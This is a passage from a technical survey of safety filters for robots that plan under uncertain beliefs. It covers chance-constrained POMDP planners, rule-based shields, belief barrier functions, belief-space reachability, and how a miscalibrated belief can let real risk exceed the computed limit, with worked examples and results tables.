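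A fixed horizon removes this obstacle. With finitely many steps, actions and observations, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and a program could in principle check them all. Even over an unlimited run, a designer can compute the risk of a given policy with finite memory. But no general method can find an acceptable policy for an unlimited run whenever one exists and correctly report when none does. Practical planners therefore either limit the horizon or may miss an acceptable policy.

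### Estimating the risk from data

A planner can also replace most of the tree with a learned estimate. In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to estimate the value of the situation, the best action and the probability of failure from a belief. They run many simulated episodes and label each moment by whether a failure occurs then or later in the episode. The network learns to predict this label from the belief at that moment. During operation, a tree search looks a few steps ahead and uses the network's estimates for everything beyond.

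The search combines the immediate risk p with the estimated later risk p′ as p + (1 − p)p′, which assumes that the two failures are independent. For the round trip over the crossing, this formula gives 19% instead of 10% if the later estimate still includes the cases in which the robot has already crashed. The formula can also underestimate the risk. An agent in the tiger problem that opens both doors in turn is certain to meet the tiger, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. For two small risks, the underestimate is at most pp′, so it matters mainly when risks are large or accumulate over many steps. Moss and colleagues also allow a discount on later risk, which lowers the estimate further.

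The network receives only the belief's mean and standard deviation. A belief split between two lanes can have the same mean and standard deviation as one spread evenly across the road, but an obstacle in the middle is dangerous only in the second case. If no action meets the limit, the search adjusts the limit for that belief. This keeps the planner from getting stuck, but it means the planner may exceed the original limit. Moss and colleagues report that the method met its safety target in tests that included aircraft collision avoidance and underground carbon dioxide storage.

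Lu and Yi's method comes with a proof, but it requires a fully observable state. It tracks how much of a cost budget remains and computes the probability of exceeding it, working backward from the final step. The transition probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from samples and assumes the worst values still consistent with the data. These can include transitions that never appeared in the samples, provided the designer knows how many successors a state can have. If the method cannot certify any policy, it returns "unresolved". The number of samples needed for the safety proof grows with the inverse square of the margin below the limit, so certifying a policy with half the margin takes about four times the data. Extending the method to beliefs would be difficult because the learner would have to estimate transitions between states it never sees.

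### Should the limit apply to every future belief?

A limit on execution risk from the start of a plan applies to an average over future readings. At the crossing, the plan "take two readings and cross only if both are clear" has an execution risk of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%. The belief in "blocked" is 1.2% whenever the robot crosses, but the plan still meets a 1% limit at the start because the robot stays put in many runs, which lowers the average.

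Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) object to this averaging. In their example, a robot must be safe with probability at least 0.7, and three equally likely observations would leave it safe with probabilities of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The average is exactly 0.7, so the plan passes, even though the first observation would leave the robot far below the required probability. They note that RAO* reduces the problem by enforcing the limit again from each later belief at which the robot still has to act. But each check still averages over everything that follows.

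They also object that the usual calculation carries forward only the safe part of the belief. The planner predicts rewards from the whole belief and risks from the safe part, and the two beliefs give different probabilities for the same future observations. With continuous observations, the planner would need two separate trees or a correction that reweights the samples.

An alternative sets two limits. A sequence of future observations is good if every belief along it assigns a probability of at least δ to being safe, and at least a share 1 − ε of the sequences must be good. The planner updates the whole belief, so it can use one tree for both rewards and risks. It can often decide early. With 100 sampled sequences and ε = 5%, it accepts a plan after 95 good sequences and rejects it after 6 bad ones. With ε = 0, it rejects a plan as soon as one belief fails to meet the δ limit.

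Suppose again that the robot will get a fourth reading halfway over the crossing. After three "clear" readings, the new rule with δ = 0.99 and ε = 0 forbids the crossing, because a "blocked" reading would raise the belief in "blocked" above 1%. A 1% limit on execution risk allows it, because the average belief in "blocked" after the next reading is still 1/730, which is also the actual probability of a collision if the model is correct. The usual constraint counts harm correctly, and in the example with three observations the robot is in danger 30% of the time under either description. The case for limiting each belief is strongest when the robot could still turn back or get help after a bad reading.

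Zhitnikov and Indelman also criticise the usual constraint for becoming harder to meet as the horizon grows. This is inherent in limiting the risk over the whole horizon, since more steps give more chances of harm. Their rule avoids the problem by limiting the risk at each step, but a 1% risk at each of 100 steps can still add up to far more than 1%. They acknowledge that the usual approach has the advantage of not continuing a run after a crash. In their simulations, the new rule led to about as many collisions as the usual constraint, but planning was much faster.

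Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, built a planner on this rule that can stop at any moment. When it finds that an action breaks the constraint, it deletes the action and removes its effect from the value estimates higher in the tree. The action it returns is safe relative to the tree built so far, which contains only a sample of the possible observations. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise learned failure estimates, such as those in ConstrainedZero, because nobody knows how far the simulated training data differ from reality. Their own planner also predicts the future with a model, which may also differ from reality.

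Limiting beliefs directly also lets a designer account for how bad the harm would be. A chance constraint treats a scraped bumper and a head-on collision alike. A designer can instead limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses a simpler model to compute upper and lower bounds on this average, then discards actions that the bounds show to be worse than others. This saves time because the planner needs the full model only for the remaining actions.

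### Expert rules on the belief

In a much simpler kind of filter, a human expert helps choose thresholds on the belief. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, built such shields for POMCP, a widely used planner that represents its belief by a sample of states and simulates many possible futures before each action. For the tiger problem, the expert writes a rule template that allows opening a door only if the probability that the treasure is behind it is at least x, where x must be above 0.9. A solver then chooses x so that the rule agrees with as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible.

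Before each real action, the shield compares the current belief with the rules and gives POMCP a list of allowed actions. If the list is empty, the planner takes a default action, such as listening. The shield restricts only the first action in each simulation. POMCP starts each simulation by picking one state from the sample and treating it as the true state, so the shield has no later beliefs to check.

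Mazzi and colleagues tested the shield by giving POMCP a wrong value for the range of possible rewards. If the value is too low, the planner can settle on a poor action without trying the alternatives. They fitted the thresholds to the faulty planner's own decisions. In the second test, a robot chooses how fast to drive through segments that may be obstructed, and the only rule covers the highest speed.

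| Test and reward range | Average return without shield | Average return with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger, 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 |
| Tiger, 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Driving, 103 (correct) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| Driving, 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| Driving, 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

In the tiger problem, the shield brought the faulty planner fully up to the correct planner's performance, because simple thresholds can describe the best policy exactly. In the driving test, it recovered only part of the loss, and the gain in the last row could be due to chance. The faulty planner also made mistakes at low and medium speed that no rule covered, such as driving slowly on a clear path. The table reports rewards, which include penalties for harm, but not how often harm occurred.

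The rules are also less strict than their stated thresholds, because the shield accepts a belief that breaks a rule if it is close enough to one that satisfies it. Mazzi and colleagues accept a Hellinger distance below 0.10, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In a problem with two states, beliefs that assign 90% and 81% probability to the same state are less than 0.10 apart, so a rule that nominally requires 90% confidence can allow an action at 81%.

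The wrong setting affected how POMCP searched for an action, but the belief remained sound. The shield took that belief from POMCP's own sample of states. If POMCP's model had overstated the sensor's accuracy, the error would have affected both POMCP's choice and the shield's check, and the shield could have approved the unsafe action.

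## How can a barrier function or a reachability calculation keep a belief safe?

A belief that meets a chance constraint now may violate it a moment later whatever the controller does, for example if the robot is moving towards a wall too fast to stop. A barrier function prevents this by limiting how fast the belief may approach the edge of the safe region. Reachability analysis computes in advance the beliefs from which the controller can keep the belief inside that region. Both methods need equations for how the belief changes over time, and measurements complicate these equations because each one changes the belief suddenly and unpredictably.

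### Barrier functions on states

Suppose first that the controller knows the state x, which changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here f describes how the state changes by itself and g describes the effect of the control u. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. This h is a barrier function if, in every safe state, some available control satisfies

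dh/dt ≥ −h

h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it gets closer to zero. If it starts at h(0), it never drops below h(0)e^(−t), so it never becomes negative.

For a robot driving straight at a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The condition then limits the speed in metres per second to the distance in metres, so the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away but only up to 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm away.

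Many robots control their acceleration rather than their speed, and acceleration does not appear in dh/dt. The designer can then use a condition that includes the second derivative, d²h/dt² + k₁h + k₂ dh/dt ≥ 0, with suitable constants k₁ and k₂. If the brakes are too weak to satisfy the condition in some safe state, h is not a valid barrier function and the designer has to choose a smaller safe set.

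### Barrier certificates for a POMDP

A belief also changes according to a known equation, Bayes' rule. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, use this to prove limits on a POMDP's beliefs without solving the POMDP. They look for a barrier certificate, a function B(t, b) of time and belief that meets these conditions:

- B is negative for every initial belief.
- At time τ, B is positive for every belief that gives the unsafe states a total probability above the limit λ.
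- No belief update increases B, whatever the action and the observation.

B uses the opposite sign convention from h, so negative values are safe. If B starts negative and never increases, it cannot be positive at time τ, so no sequence of actions and observations can lead to a belief above the limit at that time.

The certificate covers measurements because its last condition applies to every observation. This makes it very strict, since an unlikely observation counts as much as a likely one. At the crossing, a robot meets a 1% limit after three "clear" readings, but one "blocked" reading would take its belief back above 1%. No certificate can therefore prove a 1% limit for a robot that is about to take another reading, even though that reading would be "clear" nine times out of ten.

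A computer can search for certificates because Bayes' rule divides one linear function of the belief by another. If B is a polynomial, each condition requires another polynomial to be non-negative, which a solver can prove by writing that polynomial as a sum of squares.

Ahmadi and colleagues use similar functions to enclose all the beliefs that a POMDP can reach. In one example, a website schedules advertisements for a user with low, medium or high interest. Polynomials of degree three could rule out the website becoming certain that interest is high, but polynomials of degree one could not. Another example compares two algorithms, Ada-L and a greedy one, for teaching a learner to find a target on a 4 × 4 grid. For one target, certificates prove that the belief in the target reaches 80% after 6 teaching steps with Ada-L and after 11 with the greedy algorithm. When the target is the adjacent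 cell, a certificate proves the same for Ada-L after 9 steps, but the search found none for the greedy algorithm. The calculations and the simulations used the same POMDP, so neither example tests what happens when the sensor model is wrong.

These certificates check a policy but do not choose actions. In the journal version of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2020) point out that a Kalman filter fits the same framework, because its mean and covariance are the belief and its update rule describes how the belief changes.

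### A barrier function on a Gaussian belief

The belief control barrier functions of Vahs and colleagues apply this idea to control. Suppose the safe side of a wall is αᵀx ≥ β, where α is a vector of length one that points away from the wall. The distance to the wall is then αᵀx − β. If the belief has mean μ and covariance Σ, this distance has mean m = αᵀμ − β and standard deviation σ = √(αᵀΣα). As before, the chance constraint holds exactly when m ≥ zσ. The barrier function is whatever distance remains after subtracting this margin:

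h_b = αᵀμ − β − z√(αᵀΣα)

Vahs and colleagues call this quantity, h_b, the value at risk. The true distance to the wall is at least h_b with probability 1 − δ. For an estimated distance of 1 m, a standard deviation of 10 cm and a δ of 1%, h_b is 77 cm. The paper's general formula for h_b is correct, but its formula for the probability and its one-dimensional example each have a reversed sign.

Between measurements, the Kalman filter changes the belief according to

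dμ/dt = f(μ) + g(μ)u

dΣ/dt = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + Q

where A is the linear approximation of the dynamics at the mean and Q is the strength of the random disturbances. The disturbances themselves are random, but their effect on the belief is not, because the belief only records how much uncertainty they add. The condition for states therefore carries over directly as dh_b/dt ≥ −h_b.

Suppose random disturbances add 0.01 m² of variance per second. A standard deviation of 10 cm then grows at 5 cm/s, and the margin for a 1% limit grows at about 12 cm/s. If the robot drives towards the wall at speed v, the condition becomes v ≤ h_b − 0.12. At an estimated distance of 1 m, the robot may drive at up to 0.65 m/s, compared with 1 m/s if its position were known exactly. If h_b has fallen to zero, the robot has to back away at 12 cm/s or more to offset its growing uncertainty.

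Another controller proposes an action u_ref, and the filter looks for the closest action that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to dh_b/dt ≥ −h_b

The condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve in about a millisecond. The size of the belief has little effect on the solve time. A drone with 12 state variables has a belief of 90 numbers (12 for the mean and 78 for the covariance), but the solver chooses only four thruster commands.

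### Why a measurement can push the belief out of the safe set

The proof covers only the time between measurements. When a measurement arrives, the standard deviation shrinks, so the robot needs a smaller margin. But the measurement also shifts the mean by the gain times the innovation, which can bring it closer to the wall.

Vahs and colleagues give an example with a prior variance of 0.3, a sensor variance of 0.1 and a 1% limit. If distances are in metres, the standard deviation is 0.55 m, and a belief on the boundary of the safe set has its mean 1.27 m from the wall. The gain is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The measurement reduces the variance to 0.075, which halves the margin to 0.64 m. The innovation has a variance of 0.4, so the shift of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.75 × √0.4 = 0.47 m. The belief leaves the safe set if the mean moves more than 0.64 m (1.34 standard deviations)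 towards the wall, which has a probability of 9%.

Such a jump does not mean that the robot has hit the wall or that measuring is dangerous. The probability of being past the wall was 1% before the measurement, and its average over all possible measurements is still 1%. It rises above 1% after 9% of the measurements and falls below 1% after the rest. When h_b is negative, the condition dh_b/dt ≥ −h_b forces h_b to rise, so the filter steers the belief back towards the safe set, but the 1% limit does not hold until the belief gets there.

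To make these jumps rarer, Vahs and colleagues add a margin γ and require h_b ≥ γ before the measurement. If the probability of leaving the safe set may be at most ε, the margin is

γ = z_ε s − z(σ − σ⁺)

where s is the standard deviation of the shift in the mean, σ and σ⁺ are the standard deviations of the belief before and after the measurement, and z_ε is the value of z for a limit of ε. With ε = 1%, γ is 2.33 × 0.47 − 0.64 = 0.47 m, so the robot has to keep its estimated distance above 1.74 m instead of 1.27 m.

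The limit ε applies to each measurement. With ten measurements per second and ε = 1%, a robot that stays at the edge of the smaller set would average one such jump every ten seconds.

### Tests in simulation and on a drone

Vahs and colleagues first simulated a wheeled robot that had to drive around a round obstacle with a collision limit of 1%. They compared their belief barrier function with a barrier function that assumes continuous measurements and bounded estimation errors, and with a planner that optimises the next 40 steps under a chance constraint. The robot collided in 3 of 100 runs with each alternative. With the belief barrier function, it collided once without the added margin and never when the margin was included.

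The planner collided because it sometimes found no solution and had to relax its constraint. It reached the goal fastest, in 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 for the belief barrier function with the added margin. But it took 0.35 seconds per decision, about 200 times as long as the barrier function. The simulated noise followed the distributions that the estimator assumed. With 100 runs per method, the difference between zero and three collisions could be due to chance.

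The researchers then flew a small drone through a U-shaped corridor with a collision limit of 5%. A motion-capture system measured its position accurately, and they added Gaussian noise to the measurements before the estimator received them. The noise therefore matched the estimator's assumption by design, even when the noise level and measurement rate changed between parts of the corridor. All 20 flights with the belief barrier function were collision-free, while a filter that used only the mean did not meet the safety requirement. The belief barrier function made the drone more cautious. It never took the narrow gap on one side of an obstacle, but stopped in front of the obstacle and slowly moved around the other side, which took about 5 to 10 seconds.

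In the last, less controlled test, the drone measured only its velocity, with an optical sensor, while a fan blew on it and a human operator tried to steer it out of a box. Its position estimate became less certain over time, so the filter kept the drone closer to the centre, and it stayed inside the box. Vahs and colleagues do not report checking whether the noise model fitted the sensor or the fan. The model treats disturbances as random with an average of zero, but a fan may push steadily in one direction.

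### From each instant to a whole mission

Limiting the risk at each instant does not limit it over a whole mission, so *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) extends the method to cover a period of time. The extended method represents the belief by particles, a sample of possible states, so the belief no longer has to be Gaussian.

The filter simulates every particle under the dynamics with its own random disturbances and records the particle's lowest value of h since the last measurement. It sets aside the few particles with the lowest values and looks for a control that satisfies the barrier condition for all the others. With 1,000 particles and a 1% risk limit, it can set aside nine. Conformal prediction uses a sample to set a bound that a new draw will meet with a chosen probability. Here it guarantees that, if such a control always exists,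 the true state stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least 99%. The proof assumes that the particles are independent draws from the correct belief, which is only approximately true for a finite sample.

If each interval is safe with probability at least 1 − δ̄ given that the earlier ones were, a mission with M intervals is safe with probability at least (1 − δ̄)^M. To limit the risk of the whole mission to δ, the designer sets

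δ̄ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

For a 1% risk over 100 intervals, δ̄ is about 0.01%. Conformal prediction then needs about 10,000 particles, because a smaller sample cannot guarantee such a low error rate. The paper prints the formula for δ̄ as 1 − δ^(1/M), which would give 4.5% and guarantee only a 1% probability of safety over the mission.

The multiplication also requires that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. In the earlier example, a measurement did this to a belief on the boundary 9% of the time. Vahs and colleagues support the assumption by noting that they saw no such case in their simulations and experiments. Because of this assumption, the mission guarantee doesn't cover the jumps in belief that the 2023 method had to limit with an added margin.

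In one simulation, a robot measured only its distance to an antenna and had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. The full system combined the safety filter with a learned controller that seeks out informative measurements. It succeeded in 95 of 100 runs and entered the unsafe area in 2. Without the safety filter, the robot entered the unsafe area in 59 runs. With the filter but without the learned controller, it entered the area in 2 runs but reached the goal in only 5, because its position was too uncertain for the filter to let it through.

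In another simulation, a robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues allowed a 10% risk in each interval between measurements, because the robot would not have moved under a stricter limit. A ten-second run has 50 measurements, so the formula guarantees only a 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% probability of staying safe for the whole run. In the tests, the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings, which is far more than the guarantee can explain.

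These simulations use one noise model per environment and introduce no mismatch between that model and the estimator. Vahs and colleagues also tested the system on a robot that floats on air bearings and detects its impacts with the walls. They added artificial noise to its velocity measurements, but the impact detections came from a real sensor, and they do not report how often those detections were wrong.

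### When the noise depends on the position

Many sensors are more accurate in some places than in others, so the robot's route affects how uncertain its belief will be later. A filter that uses only the current belief cannot account for this. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) extends belief barrier functions to measurement noise that depends on the robot's state.

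Position-dependent noise also creates a problem for the estimator, because the noise level depends on the true position, which is unknown. In Paudel and Borquez's simulation of the car with the radio beacon, the noise level at distance d from the beacon is 0.01 + 0.01d². Their estimator calculates d from the estimated position. If the car is 2.5 m from the beacon but the estimate is 2 m, the estimator uses a noise level of 0.05 when the true level is 0.0725, which is 45% higher. The estimator can therefore be overconfident even if the designer knows the noise formula exactly.

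### Reachability with the innovation as an opponent

Reachability analysis treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance such as wind. The value V(x) is the smallest distance to the failure set that the system reaches from state x during a given period, such as the next second, if the controller acts optimally and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. If V is positive, the controller can avoid failure during that period. A filter lets the proposed action through while V is well above zero and switches to the best avoidance action when V nears zero.

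The designer has to supply the barrier function and may choose one that excludes much of the safe set. Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set from the dynamics, but if the solver uses a grid, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to approximate the value function V.

Paudel and Borquez apply this method to the belief by adding the mean and the covariance to the state. The three state variables of their car become nine, three for the mean and six for the covariance. The mean also depends on the innovation, which the controller cannot know in advance. They treat the innovation as a second opponent that can choose any value within

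|eᵢ| ≤ κ√Sᵢᵢ, where S = CΣCᵀ + R

S is the predicted covariance of the innovation, C describes how the measurements depend on the state, and R is the covariance of the sensor noise. With κ = 3, the opponent can shift each measurement up to three standard deviations from its predicted value, always in the most harmful direction.

The unsafe set also grows with the uncertainty. Paudel and Borquez extend it on all sides by κ times the largest standard deviation of the estimated position. When V is positive, the estimated position is outside this larger set. In two dimensions, a Gaussian error stays within κ standard deviations with probability 1 − e^(−κ²/2). If the covariance is correct, the true position is therefore safe at that instant with probability at least 98.9% for κ = 3 and 86.5% for κ = 2.

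This treatment of the innovation is very cautious, because real innovations rarely reach three standard deviations and don't consistently point in the worst direction. In a pursuit game, the unsafe set covered on average 13.6 times the area of the ordinary one when the position variance was 0.001, and 37 times when it was 0.05. However, a Gaussian innovation is unbounded, so a real one can occasionally exceed the assumed bound.

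### Three simulated comparisons

Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with their own version of the belief barrier function and with an ordinary reachability filter that treated the estimate as exact. They also tested the ordinary filter with a fixed margin, based on either the typical uncertainty or the largest uncertainty they considered.

In the pursuit game Air3D, an evader must stay at least 0.25 m from a pursuer that moves at the same speed and turns in the most dangerous direction. The evader knows the pursuer's position only from noisy measurements. The table gives results for three initial variances of the position estimate, with 7,500 five-second runs for each entry.

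| Filter | Collisions (variance 0.001 / 0.025 / 0.05) | Runs in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% / 28.0% / 25.4% | – |
| Estimate treated as exact | 30.4% / 26.9% / 24.3% | 22.8% / 21.1% / 19.7% |
| Fixed margin, typical uncertainty | 10.7% / 8.5% / 7.1% | 76.8% / 55.9% / 46.7% |
| Fixed margin, largest uncertainty | 7.2% / 5.0% / 4.1% | 85.5% / 64.3% / 52.7% |
| Belief barrier function | 7.7% / 5.2% / 3.8% | 76.1% / 60.6% / 51.4% |
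| Estimation-aware | 2.5% / 0.3% / 0.1% | 100% / 98.8% / 91.3% |

The estimation-aware filter had by far the fewest collisions, but it intervened in almost every run. The fixed margins worked less well because corrections to the estimate could use them up, even when the evader was turning away as well as it could. The simulated noise matched the estimator's assumptions, although Paudel and Borquez deliberately made it large. Every run started 0.3 m outside the estimation-aware filter's unsafe set, which is smaller when the initial variance is small. Runs with an initial variance of 0.001 therefore started closer to the pursuer, which probably explains why all the methods had more collisions in those runs.

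The other two tests used the quadrotor in worst-case wind and the car with the radio beacon. The table gives the results for κ = 3, with 2,000 runs for each method.

| Filter | Quadrotor collisions | Quadrotor's distance from obstacle centre at first intervention | Car collisions | Time steps in which the car's filter acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 93.4% | – |
| Estimate treated as exact | 70.8% | 0.78 m | 61.3% | 19% |
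| Fixed margin, typical uncertainty | 0.20% | 1.29 m | 0.15% | 29% |
| Fixed margin, largest uncertainty | 0% | 1.63 m | 0% | 49% |
| Belief barrier function | 2.50% | 1.96 m | 1.20% | 40% |
| Estimation-aware | 0% | 1.41 m | 0% | 29% |

Paudel and Borquez report how much the quadrotor's filters changed the controls in total, but not how often the filters acted. The estimation-aware filter changed the controls least, by 2.93 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.39 to 3.61 for the fixed margins and 7.98 for the belief barrier function. With κ = 2, the estimation-aware filter's collision rate rose to 1.55%, compared with 4.20% for the typical margin, 0% for the largest margin and 16.7% for the belief barrier function.

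The estimation-aware filter's advantage over a simple margin was much smaller here than in the pursuit game. For the car, the typical margin led to only three collisions in 2,000 runs, and a difference of three collisions could be due to chance. The margin acted as often as the estimation-aware filter and changed the steering less. However, to set this margin, the designer needs to know in advance how uncertain the estimate will be near the obstacle.

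The comparison may also be unfavourable to the belief barrier function. Paudel and Borquez's version assumes that the innovation is zero and omits the margin γ added in the 2023 paper. As a result, measurements pushed the belief out of the safe set in 78% of the car's runs. In 13% of time steps, no steering command satisfied the condition, because the car was heading straight for the centre of the obstacle, and on that heading a small turn does not immediately change how fast it approaches. In 2023, Vahs and colleagues had written that infeasibility was not an issue for their method.

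For the car, the simulated noise followed the estimator's formula, except that the simulation used the true distance to the beacon and the estimator used its estimate of that distance. The quadrotor used an H-infinity filter, an estimator designed for the worst-case disturbance, which computes an upper bound on the covariance. The initial errors matched the filter's initial uncertainty, but Paudel and Borquez do not explicitly state that the measurement noise matched the filter's settings.

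### Why 2.5% collisions do not contradict a 98.9% guarantee

In the pursuit game, the estimation-aware filter had a collision rate of 2.5% at the smallest initial variance, although its guarantee allows a risk of only 1.1%. The guarantee limits the risk at each instant, whereas the collision rate counts runs with a collision at any time in five seconds. Paudel and Borquez say they do not prove a limit for whole runs. At the estimator's usual gain in this game, an error fades over about one second, so a run contains roughly five separate errors. A 1.1% risk from each would allow collisions in about 5.4% of runs.

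The guarantee also applies only while V is positive, and the belief can leave that region in several ways. An innovation can exceed three standard deviations. The value function covers only one second, while the runs last five seconds. The neural network can also misclassify states. When Paudel and Borquez compared it with an accurate grid calculation at a variance of 0.001, it classified 8.5% of the unsafe set as safe. The simulated noise matched the estimator's assumptions, so wrong noise levels cannot explain any of these collisions.

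## What does a guarantee about a belief say about the world?

A limit on the computed risk limits real harm only if the belief's probabilities match how often events actually happen. The proofs behind chance constraints, belief barrier functions and belief reachability assume this match, and the filters do not check it. When the assumption fails, a filter can allow far more harm than its limit implies. Overconfident beliefs are the obvious cause, but a very uncertain belief can also make the computed risk too low, as satellite operators have found.

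### The argument and its premises

Let H be the history of actions and observations, b(s) the belief after that history, and q(s) the probability that the proposed action causes harm in state s. The computed risk is Σ b(s) q(s). For a filter with a limit of δ, the argument runs as follows:

1. The filter allows an action only if the computed risk is at most δ.
2. After every history, b(s) equals Pr(s | H), the true probability of state s given that history.
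3. Therefore, in the long run, at most a share δ of the allowed actions cause harm.

To prove the conclusion, we consider any history H after which the filter allows an action. The true probability of harm is then Σ Pr(s | H) q(s). By premise 2, this sum equals the computed risk, which is at most δ by premise 1. The overall rate of harm is an average of these probabilities over such histories, so it is also at most δ.

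The filter can enforce premise 1 through its own calculations. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the world, and so does the accuracy of the values q(s), which come from the model of the dynamics.

The conclusion still holds if premise 2 is weakened to require only that the belief be calibrated, meaning that harm follows in a fraction r of the cases where the filter computes a risk of r. A calibrated belief can still be useless. Suppose half of all crossings are blocked and a robot ignores its sensor. Its belief that a crossing is blocked stays at 0.5, which is calibrated, but a filter that allows at most a 1% risk never lets it cross.

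Calibration also depends on how often the robot meets each situation. Suppose it works equally often at a quiet crossing, which is blocked 10% of the time, and at a busy one, which is blocked 90% of the time. At both, it starts with a belief of 0.5 that the crossing is blocked. After three "clear" readings it computes a risk of 1/730, which is the correct rate for the two crossings together. At the busy crossing alone, the rate is 1/82, or 1.2%. If the robot moves permanently to the busy crossing, it exceeds its 1% limit even though its sensor is as accurate as before.

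### Where the proofs use the assumption

Vahs and colleagues prove theorems about the set of safe beliefs. Drawing conclusions about the robot's real position from these theorems relies on premise 2, although they call their belief for nonlinear systems "only an approximation of the true belief".

Paudel and Borquez make this step explicit. They write that a positive value of their safety function "certifies only the belief". To reach a conclusion about the true position, they assume that the estimator is consistent, meaning that "Σ is the true error covariance". They can then divide the estimation error by its computed spread and read the probability of a large error from a standard bell curve. If the computed spread is too small, the division gives the wrong answer and the rest of the proof no longer applies.

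A filter cannot test premise 2 at the moment of decision, because it has only one history and never observes the state. If it computes a risk of 0.1% and the robot then crashes, the calculation may still have been right. Only a record of many similar decisions could show that it was wrong.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be well calibrated

A theorem in Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) seems to supply the missing premise. It concerns a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and updates by Bayes' rule as the outcomes come in. Someone picks out a subset of days, such as all those with a forecast of 30%, using only information available before each outcome. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, over an endless run of such days, the frequency of rain will match the average forecast.

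A designer who fully accepts a model must therefore expect its probabilities to be calibrated. It would be inconsistent to trust the model and still expect events it gives a 1% chance to happen 5% of the time.

The theorem shows that calibration is certain under the forecaster's own probability distribution, but the forecasts may still be miscalibrated in reality. The result carries over to the real world only if every long-run pattern that has probability zero in the model also has probability zero in reality. A model with the wrong sensor accuracy fails this condition. If the sensor at the crossing is right 80% of the time instead of the assumed 90%, the model predicts about 137 blocked crossings in 100,000 after three "clear" readings, but the robot meets about 1,540.

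The controller does not learn from this, because its model treats the accuracy as a known constant. Dawid saw this as a problem for the Bayesian theory of rationality, because forecasters who are certain of their own calibration cannot treat anything as evidence that they are miscalibrated. A designer can reduce the problem by having the controller learn the accuracy from a range of possible values, but the same question arises about that larger model.

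### How much harm can a wrong belief allow?

Let b* be the true distribution over states given the history. The total variation distance d between b and b* is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For a finite set of states,

d = ½ Σ |b*(s) − b(s)|

The true risk exceeds the computed risk by Σ (b*(s) − b(s)) q(s). Since each q(s) is between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when q(s) is 1 wherever b* is greater than b and 0 everywhere else. In that case the sum equals d, so

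true risk ≤ computed risk + d

With a 1% limit and a distance of 0.1, the true risk can be as high as 11%. This happens if a tenth of the total probability belongs on states where the action is certain to cause harm, but the belief puts it on harmless states. At the crossing with the 80% sensor, the distance is 1/65 − 1/730, or 1.4 percentage points, and the bound is exact.

The bound is of little use for strict limits, because to guarantee a true risk of 0.01%, a designer would have to know that d is below 0.0001. A bound on ratios would suit small risks better. If b*(s) is at most c times b(s) in every state, the true risk is at most c times the computed risk. In the example with the 80% sensor, c has to be at least 11.2. No value of c works if the belief assigns zero probability to a possible state.

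Small errors also add up over a run. If the model's prediction for each step is within a distance of 0.001 of the truth after every history, its distribution over 100-step runs can be off by as much as 0.1. A plan with a computed risk of 1% for the whole run could then have a true risk as high as 11%.

### Errors in a Gaussian belief

The effect of an error in the belief is easy to calculate for a robot near a flat wall. A filter with a 1% limit keeps the robot's estimated position at least 2.33 computed standard deviations from the wall. If the true standard deviation is k times the computed one, the true risk at that distance is Φ(−2.33/k). If the computed standard deviation is correct but the robot is on average one standard deviation closer to the wall than estimated, the risk is Φ(−2.33 + 1). The table gives the true risk for three limits.

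| Error in the belief | 1% limit | 0.1% limit | 0.01% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| True spread 1.5 times the computed one | 6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| True spread 2 times the computed one | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| True spread 3 times the computed one | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| Mean off by one standard deviation towards the wall | 9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

A stricter limit reduces the true risk much less than it appears to. If the true spread is twice the computed one, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.01% reduces the true risk by a factor of only about four. This is because a stricter limit depends more on the far tail of the bell curve, where an error in the spread matters most.

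The total variation bound is much looser here. When the true spread is twice the computed one, the distance between the two bell curves is 0.32, so the bound allows a true risk of up to 33%, compared with the actual 12%. Much of the misplaced probability is on the side away from the wall, where it doesn't add to the risk.

Overestimating the spread is safe in front of a wall. If the true spread is half the computed one, the risk under a 1% limit falls to about 1 in 600,000, and the robot only keeps farther away than it needs to. Paudel and Borquez similarly prove that their filter's guarantee still holds if the designer replaces the covariance with an upper bound. The proof requires errors that average zero, so it doesn't show that a larger covariance protects against a biased estimate. But for other filters, a larger spread can make a dangerous action look safer.

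### When more uncertainty lowers the computed risk

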